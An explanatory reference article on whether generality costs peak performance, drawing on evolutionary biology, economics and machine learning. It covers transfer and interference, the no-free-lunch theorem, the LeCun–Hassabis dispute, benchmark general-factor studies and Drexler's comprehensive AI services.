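# Generalists and specialists in AI, biology and business: does breadth cost peak performance?

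## What it means for breadth to cost performance

A generalist is an organism, firm, computer chip or AI model that works across many environments or tasks. A specialist is one that evolution, design or training has fitted to a narrow set of them. Biologists, economists and engineers have all suspected that breadth makes generalists worse at individual tasks. The *cost of breadth* is the performance a generalist loses on one task by also doing others, compared with a specialist that has the same resources. The resources must be equal because a large hospital may set broken wrists better than a small wrist clinic does, but still worse than it would if it spent its whole budget on wrists.

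The question matters for AI risk because some scenarios depend on a single general AI outcompeting human institutions in one field after another. If breadth always lowers peak performance, some specialist would outperform such an AI in every field. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialists win for roughly this reason. Others reply that skills learned on one task carry over to the next, or that a large enough general model can make up for the loss.

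A chart can show every possible design as a point, with performance on task A along one axis and performance on task B along the other. The *performance frontier* is the outer edge of the region that designs can reach, where performance on one task can improve only if performance on the other gets worse. Biologists call this edge the Pareto front, and they call the range of environments an organism is adapted to its niche breadth. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020), a review of how pathogens come to infect few or many hosts, describes work on yeast that found such a front. Specialists had the highest performance on each metabolic function, and no strain could equal all of them at once. But many strains sat below the front, and such a strain can improve at every function until it reaches the front. Likewise, an AI model that improves at coding, law and chemistry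 in the same year may have started far below its frontier, so its gains don't rule out a trade-off there.

Breadth can lower peak performance and still be the better strategy. In the two-host models that Visher and Boots review, specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist. A generalist that keeps 70% of the specialist's performance on each of two equally common hosts does better overall than a specialist that scores 100% on one and nothing on the other.

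### Conflict, dilution and neglect

Breadth can be expensive for three separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Conflict* means that one design cannot suit both tasks. For example, a tire soft enough to grip ice wears out quickly on a hot road. The genetic version is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one variant of a gene raises fitness in one respect and lowers it in another. Extra resources do not remove a conflict, but separate parts for the two tasks might, if the organism or machine can support both and switch between them.

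*Dilution* means that a fixed resource, such as a plant's nitrogen or a firm's capital, has to stretch over more tasks. More of the resource solves this problem. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the finite energy available for each approaches zero. That is correct, but we can infer little from it about fifty or five thousand tasks, because the loss then depends on how much the tasks have in common.

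*Neglect* is a less obvious way for breadth to reduce performance. Visher and Boots trace the idea to the biologists Kawecki and Whitlock, who considered organisms that each spend their whole life in one environment but whose offspring may land in another. In any generation, selection acts only on how well an individual copes with the environment it is in. Mutations that help in only one environment therefore spread less readily, and those that harm in only one linger. Such a generalist could in principle equal every specialist, but its skills would decay because selection never maintains all of them at once. Unlike dilution, neglect results from too little exposure to each environment rather than a shortage inside the organism. In Whitlock's analysis, a larger population partly offsets this. If the generalist's population grows in proportion to the number of environments it uses, beneficial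 mutations become as likely to take hold as they are in a specialist, although they take longer to spread.

Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, an essay on bacteria grown on glucose for 25 years, describes conflict and neglect as processes that can occur together. Selection may favor traits that do harm in other environments, and traits the bacteria no longer use erode as mutations accumulate. A yeast experiment gives a reason to distinguish the two causes. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast*, populations that evolved under constant copper stress showed no sign of a trade-off with other conditions. Yet populations that evolved under changing conditions were less fit under copper than those that evolved only under copper, a gap that conflict alone does not explain.

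### How AI models learn several tasks

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training measures the network's error on examples and shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The *gradient* gives that direction. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

Most current AI systems start from a *foundation model*, a large model that is trained on broad data and can be used for, or adapted to, many tasks. This initial training is called *pretraining*. For a language model, it mostly involves predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on narrower data or tasks, such as medical images or legal contracts. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that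 the student gains the teacher's skill without repeating its training.

All three causes have counterparts in a model trained on several tasks. Conflict occurs when the gradients of two tasks push the same parameter in opposite directions. Dilution occurs because the tasks share a limited number of parameters, and neglect occurs because each task gets a smaller share of the training examples.

Breadth can also help performance through *transfer*, the improvement on one task that comes from learning another. A model trained on a lot of Spanish text needs less Portuguese text to become good at Portuguese. Transfer can also be negative, and is then usually called *interference*. Firms and organisms have something like transfer, but machine learning researchers can measure it directly by training the same network with and without the second task.

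A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that breadth need not permanently reduce a language model's performance. It concerns *excess loss*, the prediction error a model makes above the lowest attainable. If a generalist has no excess loss on an even mixture of tasks, it has none on any single task, so it matches every specialist. A specialist that treats two situations as identical will have excess loss on any other task that requires telling them apart. The premise is demanding, though, because the generalist must already have reached the optimum. The practical dispute is about how much training and how many parameters it takes to get near it.

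How a generalist is trained also affects how well it performs. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a system that learns to operate computer software by trial and error. It first trained one agent on several programs at once, and that agent did worse than agents trained on one program each. It then distilled the specialists into a single model and trained that model further on all the programs. The new model beat both the first generalist and the specialists taken together. The first generalist therefore fell short because of the difficulty of learning everything together from the start, not because of a limit on what one network could hold.

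### A toy model

The following model is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. It shows how dilution and transfer offset each other.

Suppose a developer has a training budget B and splits it evenly over n tasks. Each task receives B/n directly. Suppose also that training on any other task is worth a fraction t of the same amount of training on the task itself. The other n − 1 tasks then contribute t(n − 1)B/n, and the effective training on one task is

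(B/n)(1 + t(n − 1)).

A specialist spends all of B on its one task. With ten tasks and t = 0.5, the generalist gets the equivalent of (B/10)(1 + 4.5) = 0.55B on each task, so it needs about 1.8 times the specialist's budget to match it. With no transfer it needs 10 times the budget, and with t = 1 it needs no extra budget.

| Transfer t | Budget needed, 10 tasks | Budget needed, 100 tasks | Limit as tasks increase |
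|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × | 100 × | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 × | 9.2 × | 10 × |
| 0.5 | 1.8 × | 1.98 × | 2 × |
| 1 | 1 × | 1 × | 1 × |

The last column follows from rewriting the generalist's share of the specialist's training as t + (1 − t)/n, which approaches t as n grows. If transfer is positive, the generalist therefore never needs more than 1/t times the specialist's budget, however many tasks it learns. Without transfer, the required budget grows without limit as tasks are added. With slight interference, t = −0.05, ten tasks require 18 times the specialist's budget, and at 21 tasks the effective training falls to zero.

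The weakest assumption is that t is the same for every pair of tasks. Learning Spanish presumably helps with Portuguese more than learning chess does. As a developer adds less closely related tasks, the average t should fall, which changes the comfortable limit in the last column.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula of the same general form to results from 774 experiments that trained real models on text in more than 400 languages. Their "effective data" for one language is the text in that language plus the text in other languages, with weights estimated from the experiments. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto showed significant interference with all the other languages considered.

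Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model needs 2.74 times the total data and 1.4 times the parameters to serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. Without transfer, the data would have to quadruple. In the toy formula with n = 4, 2.74 corresponds to a t of about 0.15, but the formula leaves out the extra parameters. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the larger model needs about 3.8 times the compute, nearly as much as four separate one-language models. On this evidence, the strain on capacity nearly cancels the benefit of transfer. But the experiments cover only languages, and only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence on whether training on law helps a much larger system with chemistry.

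The toy model also leaves out how training affects performance and how much a difference in performance matters. Error usually falls as a power of the amount of data, with diminishing returns. If the exponent were 0.3, a value chosen here only for illustration, a generalist with 0.55B of effective training, 45% less than the full B, would have about 20% more of the error that further data can remove. Whether 20% matters depends on the field. It might matter a lot in one where a narrow lead takes the whole market.

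The other gap favors the generalist, because a specialist can run out of data. In the formula Longpre and colleagues use, each further pass over the same text adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. If a small field has only enough material for 0.4B of useful training, the specialist can't exceed that whatever its budget, and the generalist with 0.55B is ahead.

### Matched and unmatched comparisons

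So far both sides have had the same budget, but real rivals seldom do. If the ten-task generalist has five times the specialist's money, it gets 2.75B of effective training on each task and wins easily, even though that is 45% less than a specialist would get for the same money. A *matched comparison*, in which both sides have the same size, data, compute or money, can show whether breadth lowers performance, while a comparison of rivals as they exist shows who is ahead. People often cite one kind of comparison to answer the question that needs the other.

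*A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* describes a decades-old model from biology, the Y-model of van Noordwijk and de Jong, in which an organism acquires resources and then divides them between two traits. A trade-off appears across individuals only if they differ more in how they divide resources than in how much they acquire. *Herbivore‐induced defenses are not under phylogenetic constraints in the genus Quercus (oak)* applies this reasoning to trees. When some trees take in far more nutrients than others, the expected trade-off between growth and defense may not appear, because the better-fed trees can do better at both.

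Matching generalists with specialists for a fair comparison is hard because someone has to choose what to hold equal. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares models that handle both images and text, pairing each general model with a medical one from the same family. The paired models share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in performance comes mainly from the medical model's extra training in its field.

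Training budgets are harder to compare. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model of 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. One version, the generalist, practiced code repair, command-line work and office tasks together, while three specialists practiced one each. The generalist had a higher average success rate than the specialists, but it received as many training updates as all three combined, so each specialist had on average a third of its training. In the toy model, this compares (B/3)(1 + 2t) for the generalist with B/3 for each specialist, so the generalist wins whenever t is above zero.

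Zhang and colleagues also compared the mixed model with the office specialist after both had practiced the same number of office tasks. The mixed model peaked at 80.3% on an office benchmark and the specialist at 76.5%. Here too, the mixed model had also practiced the other two kinds of task. These results are good signs of positive transfer. They don't show how an office specialist would have done with the generalist's entire budget, which is the comparison needed to measure the cost of breadth.

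Specialist models can be cheaper to run than a generalist but cost more to train in total. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), small vision models trained on data from the one place where they would work could outperform larger models pretrained on internet images, and the small design ran four times faster. But each new place needs its own model, so training costs rise with the number of places, whereas the generalist's developer pays for training once. Which approach is cheaper overall depends on how many places there are and how heavily each model is used.

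Most recent AI comparisons are also complicated by the fact that the "specialist" is often a fine-tuned foundation model, so it already benefits from general training. Longpre and colleagues measured that benefit for single languages, using models of 2 billion parameters. A multilingual model fine-tuned on one language started well ahead of a model trained on that language from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. That count excludes the multilingual model's original training, which is reasonable for a developer who can download one but misleading for anyone who wants to know how much breadth reduces performance.

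## The view that a general AI must lose to specialists

Several writers think breadth unavoidably reduces peak performance, and by enough that no general AI could lead in every field at once. They draw on biology and engineering, and some also rely on a theorem about learning algorithms.

### Trade-offs in minds and organisms

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued for this view in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. Kelly thinks of a mind as a bundle of abilities that vary separately, and he rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder with small animals near the bottom, humans higher up and a future AI above them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, although its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Because engineers cannot optimize every dimension of anything they build, he expects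 a general mind to resemble a Swiss Army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse at each than a tool made for it. He compares AI to industrial machinery. After 200 years, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Kelly's maxim is sound for a design that can't get better at one task without getting worse at another, but he doesn't estimate how much such a design loses by being general. The comparison with machinery is weaker than it looks, because a crane and a lathe need different physical parts, while the same chips can run a model that drafts contracts and debugs programs. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong, since we know so little about what intelligence is.

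The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote a similar essay in the same year and later updated it on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than bacteria. Nobody could build such a creature, even though it is easy to define. Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans at everything. He argues that even a general intelligence that did fairly well across many domains would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to maximize others. In 2017, he thought this was already happening as narrow neural networks replaced humans, who are generalists.

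Some of Hoel's evidence is now out of date. He cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do another, and a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. In a later note, he grants that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

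The superorganism is a very demanding standard, because it must beat every specialist in that specialist's own habitat. A general AI could lose to a chess engine at chess and still outcompete most human institutions. One reader commented on the essay that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever trade-offs apply to both, and that humans may be far from their performance frontier. Hoel also suggests that higher fitness in one environment probably always means lower fitness in others. "Always" is too strong, because the yeast that evolved under constant copper stress showed no such loss, though other yeast experiments did find trade-offs.

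### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of Kelly's objection to the ladder. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible set would give a very different number. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others. They consider this much more likely than an AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

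If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we should stop asking how intelligent an AI is overall. But it doesn't follow that an AI must get worse at some skills to get better at others. We don't need an overall score to say that one system beats another on every task, just as one car can be faster, safer and cheaper than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also treat generality as a matter of degree, so their view allows for very broad systems. They warn against judging a system's breadth by a single bizarre mistake, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, because humans have blind spots too.

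### Finite resources and competition

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, make the fullest case for this view. They begin by arguing that humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that play far better are now easy to write. They argue that evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general because they can't see the abilities they lack.

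Besides the argument from finite energy described above, Goldfeder and colleagues give other reasons for expecting specialists to win. They cite ecologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one. They expect users to neglect AI models that are too costly or unreliable in the domain that matters, much as competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. They also point to interference between tasks inside neural networks, although they grant that tasks with a shared structure can help one another.

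Another argument for this view comes from planning. Finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, even when the problem is described in a simple formal language. A specialized planner can avoid the worst case by using regularities in its domain. But a general planner can use the same regularities once it recognizes the domain, and neither planner could solve a problem that has none.

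Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, whose training and design were specific to that task. They predict that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization". One way to do that is *routing*, in which a model sends each query to a subset of its parameters suited to the task.

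This exception changes what the claim means. Suppose one model contains a protein specialist and a laundry specialist and sends each request to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues would count it as a success for specialization. But its owner can sell both services, and a laundry run by people faces the same competition whether or not the model is specialized inside. For anyone worried about a single AI outcompeting many institutions, the model is therefore a general AI.

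### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel appeals to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a family of results that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to it. They take it to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and they conclude that an AI able to do anything computable is not feasible.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain a version for classification. Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. Now average its error rate on the unseen inputs over every possible labeling of the whole set, with equal weight on each labeling. For every learning algorithm A, the result is the same:

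average over all labelings f of error(A, f) = 1/2.

They illustrate this with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, all bad, and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Each could be tasty or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of the two predictions are right for someone who expects the pattern to continue, someone who expects it to reverse, and someone who expects only the second bowl to be tasty.

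| True labels of the two unseen bowls | Predicts bad, bad | Predicts tasty, tasty | Predicts bad, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every predictor averages one right out of two, because each unseen bowl is tasty in exactly half of the labelings. Knowing that six bowls are bad therefore doesn't help predict whether the seventh is tasty.

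A related theorem covers search, in which an algorithm tries one input after another to find a high or low value of an unknown function. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares any two algorithms, A and B, after each has tried m different inputs:

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B).

The sum runs over all possible functions f, and E(Φ) is the expected value of the user's chosen measure of performance. Suppose the goal is to find the lowest point of a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that heads downhill does no better than one that heads uphill.

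### From the theorem to real problems

The theorem gives specialists no advantage over generalists. Averaged over all possible problems, a learner designed for proteins is also right half the time, the same as random guessing. A specialist wins where its assumptions fit the problem, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but the theorem guarantees only that it does worse on other problems, which may be ones nobody has. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are about a billion possible inputs and roughly 2 to the power of a billion ways to label them. Almost all of those labelings look random, so a learner can do well at both law and chemistry and offset those gains with tiny losses spread across the random labelings.

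Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that giving every labeling equal weight assumes that learning is impossible, because the chance of either label in a new case stays at fifty-fifty whatever the past cases were. Under that assumption, a protein specialist would predict no better than a generalist.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, reviews a sharper form of the theorem for search. If all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set is closed under permutation. For each function in the set, the set must also contain every function made by shuffling its values among the inputs. A set of landscapes, for example, would have to include every rearrangement of each landscape's heights. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems found in practice are unlikely to meet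 this condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a great deal of structure. They measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Hardly any possible dataset can be produced by a program much shorter than the dataset itself. They cite a bound showing that at most about one string of bits in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more. Yet the real datasets they tested compressed well, so the labels are extremely unlikely to have been random.

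Neural networks seem to favor the same kind of simplicity, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, including records for predicting airline delays, into images and gave them to small vision networks. The networks predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences.

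They also tested whether one learner could replace two that suit different amounts of data. A small image network did well on small datasets but poorly on the much larger ImageNet, while a bigger network did the reverse. A weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the bigger network, did well on both.

These results undercut the claim that the theorem implies specialists are superior, but they don't show that a model can gain breadth without losing peak performance. An image network can learn a table without matching the best method designed for tables. The combined image model also contains both of the original networks, so neither network alone is a matched comparison.

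Wolpert argues that knowing some problems are more likely than others in the real world doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. Anyone who prefers simple explanations, for example, has already assumed that they are more likely to be true. If we average over all the ways of assigning probabilities to problems, all algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average needs a justification, just as the average over problems did. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify a learning method without assumptions about the world, and a specialist has no better claim to such a justification than a generalist does.

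A weaker theorem holds without the equal weights. Every algorithm that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so none can be a *universal* learner that succeeds wherever any algorithm could. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning is still possible if the environment has some structure, even when the learner doesn't know what kind. But its example, Solomonoff induction, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. The weaker theorem leaves open whether one feasible system can be excellent at the much smaller set of tasks that people care about.

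Hoel saw part of this difficulty. He notes that the theorem covers all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood, and he bases his argument on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that he applies to evolution, engineering and intelligence. The theorem's proof doesn't establish this principle, so it needs evidence from each of those fields.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable environments.

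Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. By generality he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, an idealized computer, has that capacity, and he described brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines. LeCun had offered chess as evidence that humans are narrow, since people lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

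They were not arguing about whether existing models had human-level ability. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Hassabis called those systems "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Goldfeder and colleagues answered in February 2026 that humans have neither general nor universal intelligence. They argued that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, and it can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. Kelly had raised much the same objection in 2017, writing that computers are equivalent in theory only if we ignore time and memory.

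The answer is right that a system that could eventually learn a task might learn it slowly or badly, and a specialist might win long before then. But the fraction of all possible functions is a poor measure of breadth, because almost all of those functions are noise. We can't tell from either side's argument how much performance a system would lose by covering all the jobs that employers pay for.

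### Adaptation instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. They define it as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, and leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

They also accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which scale with computing power tend to outperform methods based on domain knowledge, but they distinguish knowing a lot about a domain from concentrating on it. In their view, developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. If so, specialist systems will gain less and less advantage from human expertise built into their design. Their remaining advantage comes from concentration,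 and it shrinks as the generalist gains more from transfer.

The proposed definition, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is also very broad. The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning algorithms, so it applies to an adaptable learner as much as to AGI. Superhuman adaptable intelligence avoids the problem by covering only useful tasks, but a definition of AGI can do that too. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, already does. Goldfeder and colleagues list inconsistency as its fault, because they don't think such a system should be called "general".

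They do consider it impossible to build a system that performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level without adapting first. In practice, that system differs from theirs in the time needed to adapt. Human specialists keep their lead for as long as the system takes to learn their field. If that is an afternoon rather than a year, they have little more protection than they would against a system that knew the field from the start.

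## The views that AI can escape the cost of breadth

Critics of Kelly and Hoel mostly grant that trade-offs exist. Some argue that a general AI could still overtake people, because people fall far short of what is possible. Others argue that no single mind needs every skill, because a collection of specialized AI systems could cover every job.

### How far humans are from the frontier

The blogger Kaura replies to both essays in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura agrees that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that an AI would only have to beat humans at the skills that matter for predicting and changing the world. It could do this if humans are far from the performance frontier for those skills.

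The body sets some of the limits on human intelligence. A larger brain would need more energy, give off more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to handle complex information better, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start firing at random. Evolution also selected people for having offspring, not for reasoning well. In a social species, being likeable can help more than being right, so human minds devote capacity to social maneuvering that an engineer could leave out of an AI. Leaving it out may free less capacity than it seems, because selling and negotiating also take social skill.

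Groups of humans are also held back by having to coordinate through language, which Kaura considers vague and inefficient, and by each member's need to relearn much of what the others already know. An AI could pass information between its parts with less loss and duplication. Kaura uses Hoel's superorganism example to argue the opposite point, that human civilization, despite its clumsy coordination, already comes fairly close to an organism that can beat most others in their own habitats.

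Kaura also doubts that trade-offs have to be permanent. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a person can't change the balance between them, but a machine could switch settings to suit the task. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly say that a general model may recover specialization internally.

If Kaura is right, an AI could improve at many things at once before it had to give anything up. But the argument compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show how a general AI would perform against a specialized AI that runs on the same chips and is also free of biological limits such as the size of the birth canal.

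Kaura gives two reasons to doubt Hoel's claim that specialists would outcompete a generalist. First, people would have to know in advance which specialists they needed, against an opponent whose plans they might not understand. Second, once specialist systems produce results too complex for people to combine, someone will want a more general AI to combine them. These are good arguments for problems that span many fields, but they are weaker for a single well-defined product, such as a predicted protein structure, which a customer can buy from the specialist and use directly.

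One commenter on the essay pointed to a different limit, the minimum amount of computation that mathematicians have proved some problems require. For example, any algorithm that sorts N items by comparing them needs on the order of N log N steps. Where existing methods are already close to such a limit, neither a generalist nor a specialist can pull ahead.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies to Kelly that one mind can beat another on every dimension of intelligence. For example, every major-league center fielder runs, throws and hits far better than the post's author. The author therefore expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. The example works because it compares professionals with an amateur. Sprinters run faster than center fielders and pitchers throw harder,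 so someone can beat one rival at everything and still lose to a specialist at each skill.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a historical reason to favor generality in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first made progress by building their own knowledge of the field into their programs. Those programs later lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that made better use of ever cheaper computation.

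The lesson is about general methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on enormous amounts of search and could only play chess. But general methods make it easier for one developer to enter many fields. If the same method works for speech, images and contracts, a company can reuse its chips, software and staff, and has less need to hire experts in each field.

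### Whether abilities rise together

Language models that do well on one *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. If breadth reduced peak performance, we might instead expect a model that is unusually good at mathematics to be unusually bad at something else.

Factor analysis summarizes such patterns by looking for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. If a single number per model predicted all of its scores exactly, the first factor would explain 100% of the variance. A common version of the method uses *principal components*. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of

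r + (1 − r)/k.

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 54% of the variance with twelve tests and 62.5% with four, so using fewer tests makes the general factor look stronger.

Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, later updated with data from March 2024). Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the first factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that it explained almost 70%. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the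 structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), where the first component explained 90% of the variance, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. Krakauer also compared two periods using four benchmarks. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers turned to models that reason step by step. The drop could be an early sign of specialization, but four models are very few, and the best models were by then near full marks on some tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

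### How differences in scale can hide a trade-off

These correlations would appear even if breadth reduced peak performance, because the models differ greatly in size and training. Four invented models can illustrate this, each dividing a fixed capacity between law and mathematics.

| Model | Capacity | Law score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, favors law | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Small, favors mathematics | 10 | 4 | 6 |
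| Large, favors law | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Large, favors mathematics | 100 | 40 | 60 |

At either size, each point gained in law comes with a point lost in mathematics. Yet across all four models the two scores correlate at 0.82, which happens to equal the average Krakauer reports across eight benchmarks. The Y-model from biology predicts the same effect.

A fair test would therefore compare models of the same scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2026), partly did this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of reasoning and language problems. For each set, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across sets. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs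 of sets became slightly negative. In the invented example, the same step would change the correlation from 0.82 to −1.

Size accounts for part of the pattern, but a good deal remains, which is some evidence against a severe trade-off among these tests. It isn't conclusive, because Kearns controlled for parameters but not for training compute. Developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data, and the better-trained one may do better at everything.

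Kearns goes further, concluding that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. When Kearns let size influence the factors directly and also adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for leveling off near the maximum, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But adjusting the scores without including size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the adjustment, not the control for size, seems to have broken up the general factor.

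Benchmark comparisons also leave out many of the strongest specialists. A chess engine, for example, can't answer law exam questions, so it isn't in the data. The correlations fit Kaura's claim that developers can still improve many abilities at once, but they can't replace a matched comparison of generalists and specialists.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different way for AI to be broad without losing peak performance. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of systems. Each system is a service that does a bounded task with bounded resources and time.

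The collection becomes general because developing new services is itself a task that AI services could do. Researchers build an AI system by defining a problem, choosing an objective and running an optimization method, and AI could gradually take over each of those steps. When a new need arose, a development service could train a system for it or combine existing ones. No single system would have to do everything, so none would lose performance by being broad. The burden would instead be building many systems and getting them to work together. Drexler saw no compelling value in putting all the systems' abilities into one agent.

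A narrow job can require broad knowledge. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples of a specialized service, but a superhuman translator would need to know a lot about engineering, history and science. Some of the services he describes would therefore need training nearly as broad as a generalist's.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the report for the forum LessWrong, expected services to arrive first because structured systems tend to work sooner and with less compute. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He based this on the record of *end-to-end* training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to final output. In vision and language, such networks had beaten systems that engineers had divided into stages.

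Drexler argues in the report that end-to-end training is compatible with services, because general ability consists of many tasks, and each can have its own end-to-end system. The record Shah cites is consistent with this argument, since the networks that first won at image recognition were specialists. End-to-end training removed the divisions within a task, so its success doesn't show whether removing the divisions between tasks would help as much.

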